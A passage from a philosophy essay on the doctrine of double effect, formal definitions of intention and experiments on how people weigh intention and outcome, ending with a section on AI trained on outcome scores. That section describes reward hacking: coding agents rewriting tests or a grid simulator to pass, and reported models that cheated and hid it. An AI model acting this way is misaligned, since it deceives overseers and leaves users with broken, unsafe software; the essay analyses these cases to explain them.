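Quinn's test rules out some acts that double effect traditionally allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Defenders of double effect usually say he only foresees his death, but he deliberately uses his own body to absorb the blast. Killing an attacker in self-defence can be direct agency too, although the doctrine began with Aquinas's argument that such killing can be permissible. Quinn can say that these acts have strong justifications, but then those justifications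 make the acts permissible, not the difference between means and side effects.

Fischer and colleagues argue that the closeness problem also comes back. In their example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but he would feel awkward with Sam there. He gets rid of Sam with a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver crashes into Sam on the way there and kills him. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose, he violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and Sam died as a result. This is harmful direct agency by Quinn's definition, but double effect is not supposed to condemn people like Jack.

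Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from the part of the plan that was useful. Jack needed Sam to be out of the library, but the drive to the coffeehouse killed him. The terror bomber could similarly say that he needed the civilians only to *seem* dead, and that actually being dead was what harmed them. With enough skill at special effects, he might have made them seem dead without killing them. The rule therefore applies to both Jack and the bomber if it is loose, and to neither if it is strict.

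A simpler repair is to require that the agent foresees the harm, which Jack didn't. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless include this requirement in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), which adopts Quinn's distinction and holds that, where an agent foresees the harm, direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. Their 2015 survey, *So Close, Yet So Far*, argues that all the attempts they examined to solve the closeness problem fall short, and that it would be better to avoid the problem in this way.

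They also rejected Nagel's idea that such acts are wrong because they aim at evil. If "evil" means something morally wrong, the explanation is circular. If it means something bad for somebody, aiming at it often seems innocent, as when a surgeon amputates a leg.

Requiring foresight doesn't resolve every case. Fischer and colleagues describe a terror bomber who aims at a school, misses and hits a hospital. The people she meant to use are unharmed, and she had no plans for the people she killed, so by Quinn's definition her agency is indirect. Yet she wanted to frighten the enemy by killing civilians, and she did. We could answer that her plan was to catch *some* civilians in an explosion. That seems right, but it requires us to choose how to describe her plan, which Quinn hoped to avoid.

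### Chappell's appeal to shared understanding

Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, thinks the search for a measure of closeness is a mistake. Suppose we bury a time capsule with a label saying that nobody should open it until 2350. We intend to dig a hole, which is very close to our bodily movements, and to tell people in 2350 about our lives, which is very distant from them. Supplying looters in the twenty-second century with something to steal falls somewhere in between, but we don't intend it, although we know that we may be doing it. Any rule that counts whatever is close enough as intended will either leave out the message or include the looters.

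How likely a result is doesn't settle whether it is intended, either. When Chappell goes for a bike ride on a windy afternoon, he foresees with certainty that the ride will slightly change the local health statistics and that any phone calls will go unanswered, but he intends neither. He intends to break a personal record, although that is very unlikely.

Chappell's alternative starts from the claim that intentions are normally public. If a man licks his lips, feels for his wallet and pushes open the door of a bar, we can see that he intends to buy a drink. We understand what people are doing through a shared repertoire of actions, much as we understand what they say through a shared language. People can't choose their own descriptions of what they do any more than they can make their words mean whatever they like. By our common standards, cutting off someone's head *is* killing them, so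 a person who intends one intends the other. The terror bomber's talk of seeming deaths is like the "little speech" that Anscombe ridiculed.

Chappell warns opponents of abortion not to rely on such speeches themselves. If a surgeon who crushes an unborn child's skull to save the mother can say he is only rearranging some tissue, then the pilot who bombed Nagasaki can say he was only pressing a button to end the war.

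This is a good account of how we normally know what people intend, and it easily settles the potholers' case. But it helps less with the tactical bomber, who drops live bombs knowing that they will land on people's houses. Many competent speakers would say that he killed those people intentionally, and others would disagree. The split may reflect their views about the raid, since people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If our shared understanding of acts already includes moral judgments, we can't use it to explain why one raid is wrong and the other isn't.

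### The Loop and Kamm's party

Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop case raises a different difficulty for double effect. In the ordinary trolley case, a bystander turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one man. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main track, so the trolley would kill the five from the other direction if the man's body didn't stop it. Thomson thought that an extra stretch of track could hardly make a major moral difference. But the bystander now seems to be using the man as a means, so a defender of double effect has to forbid turning the trolley or show that the bystander doesn't intend it to hit him.

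Frances Kamm argues that the bystander doesn't intend to hit the man. In her account, the bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. Turning it creates a new danger, that it will hit them from behind, and hitting the man removes that danger. The bystander wouldn't turn the trolley if the man weren't there, and so acts *because* the man will be hit, but not *in order to* hit him. Kamm calls this the doctrine of triple effect, because it adds a third kind of effect to those we intend and those we merely foresee.

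In her everyday example, I want to give a party to have fun with my friends, but I wouldn't give it if I had to clean up alone. I know they will feel obliged to help, so I go ahead. I give the party because they will help, but not in order to get their help. Chappell accepts that we can act because of an effect without aiming at it. Cyclists wouldn't go for a ride unless they expected motorists to try not to kill them, but getting motorists to try is not their purpose in riding.

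Kamm's distinction doesn't excuse the terror bomber. My party would be fun even without the help, whereas bombing the houses achieves nothing he wants apart from its effect on the people in them. Loop is less clearly like the party. A critic can say that the bystander wants the five to live, not just to avoid being hit from the front, and that turning the trolley saves them only if it hits the man.

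### A definition with numbers

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a situation with variables, such as whether the civilians die, and equations for which variables affect which. They also assume the agent scores every outcome and chooses the act with the highest expected score.

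Let U(a) be the expected score of the act a that the agent performs. Let U(b, R) be the expected score of some alternative act b if the results R were guaranteed to turn out as a would have made them. The agent intends to affect every result in the set R if two conditions hold:

1. U(a) ≤ U(b, R) for at least one alternative b.
2. For any smaller set R* taken from R, including the empty set, U(a) > U(b, R*) for every alternative b.

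The first condition means the agent would have no reason left to prefer a once the results in R were guaranteed. The second removes anything from R that isn't needed for this.

Suppose that for both bombers victory has a value of 100, the civilian deaths have a value of −20 and flying the raid has a value of −10. The only alternative is to stay at home.

| | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
| --- | --- | --- |
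| Flies the raid | 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 | 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 |
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at home, with the deaths guaranteed | 100 − 20 = 80 | −20 |

If the civilians were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would get his victory without flying. Staying at home would score 80 and flying would score 70, so he intends to affect whether they die. The tactical bomber wouldn't get his victory by staying at home, because the factory would still be standing. He would still prefer to fly, so the deaths aren't his reason for flying.

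The second condition matters for the tactical bomber. If we guaranteed both the deaths and the destruction of the factory, staying at home would score 80 for him too. But if we guaranteed only the destruction, staying at home would score 100, so the deaths don't count as intended.

We need *sets* of results because a person can have several reasons for an act. In an example adapted from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella. He gains 50 points for each death and loses 10 points by planting the bomb, so he scores 90. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb, because doing nothing would score only 50. The same is true of Sibella. He would do nothing only if both deaths were guaranteed without the bomb, which would score 100, so he intends both.

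Acts with uncertain results need a further step. A surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, knowing that the operation may be fatal, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but nobody would say that he intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that, of the results an agent thinks possible, the agent intends the one with the highest expected score, which here is the cure.

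Guaranteeing a result in this kind of model works like the third version of Bennett's question, because we change only what follows from the deaths. But in Bennett's test the raid happens without the deaths, while in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's the deaths happen without the raid. The two tests give the same answer about the bombers but different answers about Kamm's party. Suppose the fun adds 10 to the party's score and cleaning up alone subtracts 12. Without help, the party would score minus 2 and I would cancel it, so by Bennett's test I intend my friends to help. If their help were guaranteed, I would still give the party, because canceling it would score 0 instead of 10. So by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definition I don't intend their help, which is the answer Kamm wants.

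The result also depends on which alternatives we compare. In another of their examples, someone can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10 to this person, the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1, and saving Tom and Jim would ruin a pair of new shoes, which subtracts another 10.5. Saving George scores 9 and saving Tom and Jim scores 8.5, so the rescuer saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, the rescuer intends to save George and has no intention about the shoes. If we include saving Tom and Jim, the rescuer also intends to spare the shoes, because saving Tom and Jim would score 19 if it didn't ruin the shoes.

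Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice. That gives a sensible verdict on the rescuer, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to use intentions to determine the moral choice.

### Choosing the variables and the links

The table treats the civilians' deaths as a single variable. Bennett's terror bomber would insist on two, one for whether the civilians are out of action until the war ends and one for whether they are permanently dead. We can change the variables and the links between them without changing any of the scores.

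| What causes what | Terror bomber's score at home, with the deaths guaranteed | Does he intend the deaths? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The raid causes deaths, and the deaths cause victory | 80 | yes |
| The raid puts people out of action during the war, which causes both victory and permanent death | −20 | no |
| The raid causes deaths, the deaths make people seem dead, and that causes victory | 80 | yes |

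In the second row, guaranteeing the deaths means only that the civilians will be dead after the war, which does not help win it. The bomber intends to put them out of action, and their permanent deaths are a side effect.

The third row solves the problem if the bomber says he needs people to appear dead, since people usually appear dead because they *are* dead. But Bennett's bomber says he needs the first part of a long period in which they are out of action, and the first part of a period isn't caused by the rest of it. The second row therefore fits his case more naturally.

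Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in Loop. If we use separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him. If we use one variable for both, the bystander intends his death. They think the single variable is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

Gilbert Harman had made a similar suggestion to Bennett, that we shouldn't attribute to people intentions more precise than their thoughts. Bennett replied that a pilot needs only to have had the thought to meet this condition, perhaps as a passing fancy about the film running backwards after the war, and that he may even get it from being asked the test question. It would be strange if a dull pilot intended to kill civilians and a more imaginative one, flying the same raid for the same reason, didn't.

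Whether Kamm is right about Loop also depends on how the variables are linked. If each death counts as minus 1, turning the trolley scores minus 1. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's equations, the trolley stops whenever it hits the man. If we leave the lever alone but guarantee the hit, the five survive and the score is again minus 1, so the bystander intends the hit.

Kamm would describe the situation differently. A man crushed on the loop does nothing to stop a trolley that is heading straight for the five on the main track. If we guarantee that he is hit and leave the lever alone, all six die and the score is minus 6. The hit doesn't count as intended as part of a larger set either, because guaranteeing that the trolley leaves the main track would be enough without it. On these equations, the bystander doesn't intend to hit him. The calculation makes the disagreement clearer, but we have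 to settle that disagreement before we can write down the equations.

In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) defends double effect against this problem. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* compares several versions of the objection and argues that the strongest is a dilemma nobody has solved.

### A definition for artificial agents

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises the 2018 definition so that it can apply to AI systems. It starts from the same idea, that an agent intends to cause a result if another act would be as good as the one it chose, were that other act guaranteed to cause the result too. With the scores given above, the revised definition also implies that the terror bomber intends the deaths and the tactical bomber doesn't.

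They change what the definition implies when chance is involved. Their example is a recommender system that gets a reward when a user keeps watching. It usually earns this by choosing content the user likes or finds addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the system, though it can do nothing to cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner pick out the best possible result, so their definition implies that the system intends the user to "watch" while asleep and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that it chose the content to produce.

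Ward and colleagues avoid both mistakes by guaranteeing a result only in cases where the agent's choice affects it. They give the example of a spy who sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy hasn't intentionally caused that, even though the spy welcomes it.

They also prove that an agent can intend a result only if a chain of causes runs from the agent's decision to the result, and from the result to something the agent values. This is a useful first check because it needs only a diagram of what affects what. If a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and doesn't care that the fire destroys his neighbour's car, he doesn't intend the car's destruction, because it doesn't lead to anything he values.

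But the check can't distinguish between our two bombers. Both care about the deaths, so in both diagrams the deaths affect something the pilot values. A tactical bomber who didn't care about civilians would more easily pass as someone who didn't intend to kill them.

On this definition, the variables have to be the agent's own. Both papers discuss an old example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intentionally kill him on the road. The definition gives this result only if the uncle and the pedestrian have separate variables, because Louis thinks of them as different people.

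We can at least ask a person what they intended. For an artificial system, Ward and colleagues offer a second version of the definition that relies only on behaviour. We guarantee a result in advance and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always acts optimally, however we change its circumstances, and chooses its action over the alternative only to get a higher score. Even then, an observer who divides up the situation differently from the system may attribute to it an intention it doesn't have.

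## Experiments on how people weigh intention and outcome

Philosophers on every side of this debate appeal to what "most people" think about cases involving bombers, surgeons and trolleys. Psychologists have tested some of these claims, usually by changing one detail of a short story at a time and comparing people's answers. They have found that the weight people give to intentions depends on the question they are asked and the society they live in.

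### Drunk drivers and burned hands

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two men who drive home drunk and skid on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced at least two and a half years in prison for manslaughter. They seem to have behaved equally badly, yet it feels wrong to give them the same punishment.

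Cushman suspected that people consider different facts when they judge whether an act is wrong and whether it deserves punishment. In three web experiments with 1,120 people, each participant read eight stories. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. The versions differed in whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed the welding would burn it, and whether it did. Each participant answered only one type of question, on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much of the variation in the answers each factor explained in the first two experiments.

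| Question | What Jenny believed | What Jenny wanted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

A utilitarian who judges acts by their actual results means something very different by "wrong" than these participants did. But Jenny's beliefs affected judgments of wrongness about three times as much as her desires did, and a consequentialist who judges acts by their foreseen consequences can accept most of that. The 21 per cent for desire is better evidence for critics who focus on intention, although wanting a harm isn't quite the same as aiming at it. The exact percentages also depend on the stories, in which Jenny either clearly expected the burn or clearly didn't.

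The second row is awkward for Scanlon, who thinks permissibility doesn't depend on the agent's state of mind. He could reply that the participants were judging Jenny rather than her action. People do sometimes separate the two judgments. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which participants thought badly of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they judged the killing to be right.

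In some versions of Cushman's third experiment, the partner lets go of the metal Jenny is welding but then picks up a different hot piece and gets burned. Strangely, participants blamed Jenny less for trying to burn her partner in these versions than when the partner escaped unhurt. Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the agent's state of mind. On this account, when a different piece of metal burns the partner, people blame Jenny less because the first process leads them to conclude that she didn't cause the harm. When nobody gets burned, there is no harm to trace, so they judge her mainly by her bad intention.

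It is hard to think of a moral theory that would recommend this leniency. An attacker who swings an iron bar at a hiker and misses doesn't deserve less blame just because a falling rock then breaks the hiker's leg.

More recent work also finds that intention has a large effect on punishment. *When empathy leads to aggression*, published in May 2025, reports average punishment ratings of 54.5 for deliberately harming a person and 21.4 for harming one by accident. Participants wanted to punish deliberate damage to an object (37.1) more than accidental harm to a person.

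### Carelessness, age and mental effort

People may punish accidents because they suspect carelessness. Cushman tells readers of his stories that Jenny doesn't expect to hurt anyone, but not whether she should have. If the hand gets burned, readers may decide that she ought to have taken more care, in which case they are judging foreseeable consequences. Kupfer and colleagues report that Kneer and Machery tested this in 2019. People inferred more negligence when the harm was severe, but they still recommended harsher penalties for severe harm when the researchers controlled for that inference. Some of the extra punishment therefore seems to be for bad luck.

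The same review describes how these judgments change with age. Three-year-olds often blame accidental and intentional harm equally. By four or five, children are less likely to call an accident "naughty", but their views about punishment depend on outcomes until about seven. Between about 60 and 90, people again judge accidents more harshly and become more inclined to see negligence in them.

People who do a second task while judging a story can still tell whether a harm was accidental, but they condemn accidents more severely than people who can concentrate. People who reason well are also more forgiving of accidents. So excusing an accident seems to take some mental effort.

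People also use information about intentions unevenly. In one American experiment, strong partisans blamed a rule-breaker less after learning that the person had acted by accident or for a good reason, but their blame fell by a smaller amount if the person supported the other party.

In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation* (2010), Young, Camprodon and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to a brain region that helps people think about others' beliefs. According to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*, eight people took part in one experiment and twelve in another, rating acts from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). After stimulation, participants rated failed attempts to harm as more permissible. Young told reporters that they also judged accidents more harshly.

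Stimulating a nearby region made almost no difference, which suggests that the effect was specific to the targeted region. But the samples were tiny, and Rebecca Saxe, one of Young's co-authors, told MIT News that the stimulation biases people's judgments without completely reversing them. Later results vary. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulation sometimes mainly affects judgments of failed attempts and sometimes mainly affects judgments of accidents.

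Even if the effect were perfectly reliable, we couldn't conclude from it whether intentions *ought* to matter. Anscombe could say that the pulses temporarily damaged these people's moral judgment, while a utilitarian could reply that they temporarily removed a prejudice.

### Ten societies

Most of this research used participants from rich Western countries. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa.

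Each participant heard four stories, each about a person who hits someone, poisons a village well, takes someone else's bag or breaks a food taboo. In some versions, the act was deliberate or the person had a reason to do it. In others, it was an accident or the person had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

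Across all ten societies, the odds of a rating one point harsher were about 5 times as high for a deliberate act as for an accident. If the odds were even for an accident, they would be 5 to 1 for the deliberate act, raising the probability from 50 to about 83 per cent. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but by only 1.5 for the food taboo.

The effect of intent also depended on the society. It was largest in the two Western samples and not significant overall among the Himba, herders in southern Africa, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the Western pattern may reflect fairly recent cultural norms rather than human nature.

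With about 32 people per society, a study can easily miss a moderate effect, so we shouldn't infer that intentions mean nothing to the Himba. But later work supports the result from Yasawa, where some norms discourage speculating about what others are thinking. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* compares Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Fijians of Indian descent and North Americans. The Yasawa islanders judged accidents more harshly than either of the other groups. Prompting participants to focus on thoughts also changed the islanders' judgments most, so they may be able to consider intentions but not usually do so when judging an act.

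The food taboo result matches earlier findings that intent counts for less when people judge "impure" acts than when they judge harmful ones. This difference may come partly from the stories used in the experiments, since those about impure acts often differ in other ways, such as how strange the act is and whether it affects anyone besides the person who does it. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) is a preregistered replication designed to test whether the choice of stories explains the difference.

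### Trolleys in 42 countries

Barrett and colleagues compared deliberate harm with accidents. Defenders of double effect need a finer distinction, between harm used as a means and harm that is a side effect. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) tested whether people draw this distinction. They asked 70,000 visitors to a website what a man should do in three trolley cases where he can save five people, but one other person will die as a result. The percentages are averages across countries.

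- **Switch**, the ordinary trolley case: 81 per cent said he should turn the trolley towards one worker.
- **Loop**, where the worker's body has to stop the trolley: 72 per cent said he should turn it.
- **Footbridge:** 51 per cent said he should push the large man.

The order was the same in all 42 countries, whereas an earlier project had found a significant difference between Switch and Loop in only 11 of 19 countries, often with small samples. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, by Ziano, Wang and colleagues, replicated an older finding that people think better of acts that cause harm as a by-product than of acts that cause it directly.

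The numbers give less support to double effect. Support is only 9 points lower in Loop, where the worker's death is arguably a means, than in Switch, where it is a side effect. It falls by another 21 points in Footbridge, where the act also requires physical force. Slightly more than half of the participants would push the large man, although philosophers usually report that most people think this is wrong. The sample may partly explain this, since visitors chose to take part and about a third were young, college-educated men.

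Countries also differed in how readily people accepted *any* sacrifice. Acceptance was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 for the three cases). Awad and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save five, so someone who can't easily replace friends has more to lose by endorsing the sacrifice. If this is right, some people may reject it partly to look trustworthy.

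### Pain and damage that seem worse when someone meant them

Few experiments bear directly on the two hikers. Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, gave electric shocks to 43 people who thought a partner in the next room was choosing tasks for them. In one group, the partner chose the shock over a task about musical pitch. In the other, the partner chose the pitch task, but participants knew the computer would switch it to the shock without telling the partner. Both groups saw which task was coming, so neither was surprised.

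The researchers set the shocks to the same level of discomfort for everyone. On a seven-point scale, intended shocks averaged 3.62 and unintended ones 3.00. People also got used to the unintended shocks but not to the intended ones.

In *The Power of Good Intentions*, Gray (2012) added a third group, who believed their partner thought each shock would earn them a ticket for a $50 lottery. Average pain ratings were 4.48 for malicious shocks, 4.23 for unintended ones and 3.95 for kind ones. Since the kind shocks were just as deliberate as the malicious ones, the extra pain of malicious shocks seems to come from the perceived motive rather than from intention as such.

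These studies are small, and the difference in pain between malicious and unintended shocks was much smaller in the second. If the effect is real, it supports the hedonist's explanation of why attacks are usually worse than accidents, since the extra pain depends on what victims believe about the person hurting them.

Onlookers exaggerate intended harm as well. In 2013, the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske published *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*. In the first study, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost employees part of their pay. Participants who were told he had done it deliberately, to make people work harder for future profits, judged the pay cut more harmful to employees and their families than the other participants did, although the loss was the same.

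The next studies used a question with a correct answer. Participants saw a list of losses from a water shortage, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and then estimated the total. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people who blamed a drought were accurate to within about $100. Those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the water overestimated by about $2,200, and paying people for accuracy didn't remove the bias. Ames and Fiske found that a desire to blame the culprit explained the whole effect.

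Legal training doesn't seem to stop intentions from affecting how severe people think a harm is. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and other people all rated deliberate harms as more severe than comparable accidents. The judges and attorneys rated accidents as less harmful than the others did, but rated deliberate harms about the same, so the gap was if anything wider among the experts.

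This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the feeling that the attack was worse than the rockfall. A critic could say that the employees really did suffer something worse when their boss meant to hurt them, but the crop loss was a fixed sum of money. If people judge a $600 loss to be larger when they learn that someone caused it deliberately, they may also judge the hiker's pain to be greater in the attack, even when a philosopher stipulates that it is the same. Ames and Fiske suggest that governments may spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism for this reason. The coastguard who has to choose between stopping a murder and saving swimmers could make the same mistake.

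The critic's best response would be a better experiment. Researchers could ask people to add up the damage from an attack and from an accident, keep only those who correctly found the totals equal, and then ask them which event was worse. If they still chose the attack, an exaggerated estimate of the damage couldn't easily explain their answer.

### The chairman who doesn't care

The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people's moral views affect what they call intentional. In his story, a chairman hears that a new programme to increase profits will also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and approves the programme. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the chairman was just as indifferent, most people said he didn't help it intentionally.

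In both stories, his attitude is the same and the effect on the environment is a foreseen side effect. This is why Cushman varied beliefs and desires separately instead of relying on a single idea of intentional action.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated published experiments at many sites, found an even larger difference than Knobe had. It did not reproduce a related result from a study of 44 people, who had called a film director's act more intentional when he encouraged gay kissing than when he encouraged kissing in general. Among the 7,117 people in the replication, the averages were almost identical, at 3.48 and 3.51 on a seven-point scale. Disapproval therefore doesn't produce the effect in every story, although many of the new participants may not have disapproved of gay kissing.

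Researchers disagree about the cause. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* argues that emotion makes people call bad side effects intentional, while ideas about what is statistically normal make them deny that good side effects are intentional. *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios* suggests that the details of the chairman story may be responsible, since most intentional actions in everyday life are meant to have good results.

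Whatever its cause, the finding is a problem for anyone who treats intention as neutral evidence. If people say that a pilot killed civilians intentionally because they have already decided that the raid was wrong, they can't also use his intention to show that it was wrong. Two observers who agree about every fact could disagree about a tactical bomber's intention simply because one of them opposes the war.

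Defenders of double effect can reply that they never meant "intentionally" in its everyday sense. They ask whether the harm was an end or a means, and for the chairman, harming the environment was neither. This answer protects the principle, but these defenders can no longer cite ordinary talk about intentional killing in their support. They also need to show that moral disapproval doesn't influence judgments about means, which are already hard to make in cases like Loop.

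### Are the intuitions evidence?

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, thinks that experiments like these should make us trust some of our moral reactions less. On his dual-process theory, summarised in *tDCS Over DLPFC Leads to Less Utilitarian Response in Moral-Personal Judgment*, we make moral decisions with both automatic emotional responses and controlled reasoning about costs and benefits. Pushing someone off a footbridge sets off an emotional response that is too strong for the reasoning to overcome. Greene's case against relying on this reaction runs roughly as follows:

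1. People object more to killing in Footbridge than in Switch partly because it involves physical force.
2. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills with his hands or with a lever.
3. The reaction to Footbridge is therefore partly a reaction to something irrelevant, and we should give it less weight.

The second step is a moral claim, so no experiment could establish it. Most defenders of double effect would accept it anyway, because they object to using the man, not to touching him. To threaten their principle, Greene also has to show that people distinguish means from side effects for a morally irrelevant reason.

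The legal scholar John Mikhail interprets the same cases differently. He compares moral judgment to grammar. Speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail thinks people similarly sort acts into ends, means and side effects and apply unconscious rules to them. One of these rules resembles double effect. On this view, our reaction to Footbridge comes from a principle and not just from a feeling about pushing.

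The order shared across 42 countries supports Mikhail's theory, and Awad and colleagues think it more likely to come from basic mental processes than from local customs. The 21-point drop between Loop and Footbridge fits Greene's theory better. Barrett's results count against the idea that everyone gives intentions the same weight, but Mikhail could say that societies share a rule about means but differ in how readily they excuse accidents.

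The research on mental effort complicates Greene's argument. Kupfer and colleagues note that good reasoners make more consequentialist choices in dilemmas, as Greene would expect. But they are also more willing to forgive accidents, while distracted people focus more on the harm done. If we should distrust our quick reactions, we should distrust both the urge to punish Jenny for an accident and the reluctance to push the man.

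A better test would use levers in every case, with no pushing, and change only whether the victim's death is needed to save the five. Mikhail should expect a clear gap between verdicts on the two kinds of case, even in societies like Yasawa and among people who have never heard of trolleys. If the gap disappeared, or changed with the order of the questions, Greene's view would look stronger. Researchers should also ask some participants about the agent's aim before they give a moral verdict and others afterwards. If the order changed what people said about the aim, Mikhail would have trouble claiming that we work out intentions first and judge acts second.

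Even if the experiments clearly supported Mikhail, they wouldn't prove that double effect is true, since everyone could be following the same mistaken rule. Results that supported Greene wouldn't prove utilitarianism either, because utilitarians also rely on an intuition when they say that pain is bad. Ames and Fiske could show that their participants were wrong because they knew the correct total for the water damage. Nobody has a correct total for how bad an attack is, so critics and utilitarians have to test their intuitions against other moral beliefs, which the experiments can't do for them.

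## Judging AI systems that are trained and scored on outcomes

Developers often train and test AI systems on scores computed from results. Such a score treats two ways of reaching the same result alike unless its designers made it record the difference. The objection about the rockfall and the attack therefore has a practical counterpart in AI.

### What an outcome measure leaves out

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. The system tries something, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe an ideal version of such a system. Let π be a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving. Let ρ(o | π) be the probability that this policy leads to outcome o, and let r(o) be the score of that outcome. A fully capable system follows the policy with the highest expected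 score:

Σ ρ(o | π) × r(o), summed over all outcomes o

The policy affects this sum only through the probabilities. If two policies lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, they get the same score, even if they involve different actions. A utilitarian who judges acts by their expected results uses the same formula, with happiness as the score.

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software, is asked to fix a faulty program. It scores 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. An honest repair works 70 per cent of the time, so its expected score is 0.7. Rewriting the tests so that the program passes works 99 per cent of the time, for an expected score of 0.99, so training will favour rewriting the tests.

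Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't want. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked.

Reward hacking shows how much a consequentialist depends on having the right ranking of outcomes, since a capable system will exploit whatever the ranking leaves out. It doesn't show that consequentialism is false. A utilitarian would also condemn rewriting the tests, because people will suffer when the faulty program fails. The mistake is in the score, which counts passed tests instead of working programs.

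### The catastrophe theorem

Marklund and colleagues ask when reward hacking would lead to catastrophe. They call an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes, and "deontological" if it scores actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Philosophers use "deontological" more narrowly than this definition, which would cover even the objective of a system trained to imitate a torturer.

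One example is a coding agent that manages the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on how few outages occur and whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This raises both its score and the risk of a huge blackout. The designer could forbid this trick after discovering it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

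The formal model has a designer with true preferences, which give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The system maximises a proxy, a score that only approximates those preferences. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines:

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average result of a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
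- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average result of a fully capable system that maximises a score chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

A catastrophe is an average result below some safety threshold V†. The threshold is at least V̄ + σ̄/2 and at most V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results in the second case.

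The main theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about the world. It also assumes that what the system is able to bring about is independent of what the designer values. Finally, it assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good tells the system nothing about any other. Under these conditions, a system that knows the world perfectly can avoid catastrophe only if

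I ≥ (1/p) × D

Here I is how many bits of information the proxy contains about the designer's true preferences. Each outcome has a probability, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, here V† and V̄ + σ̄/2.

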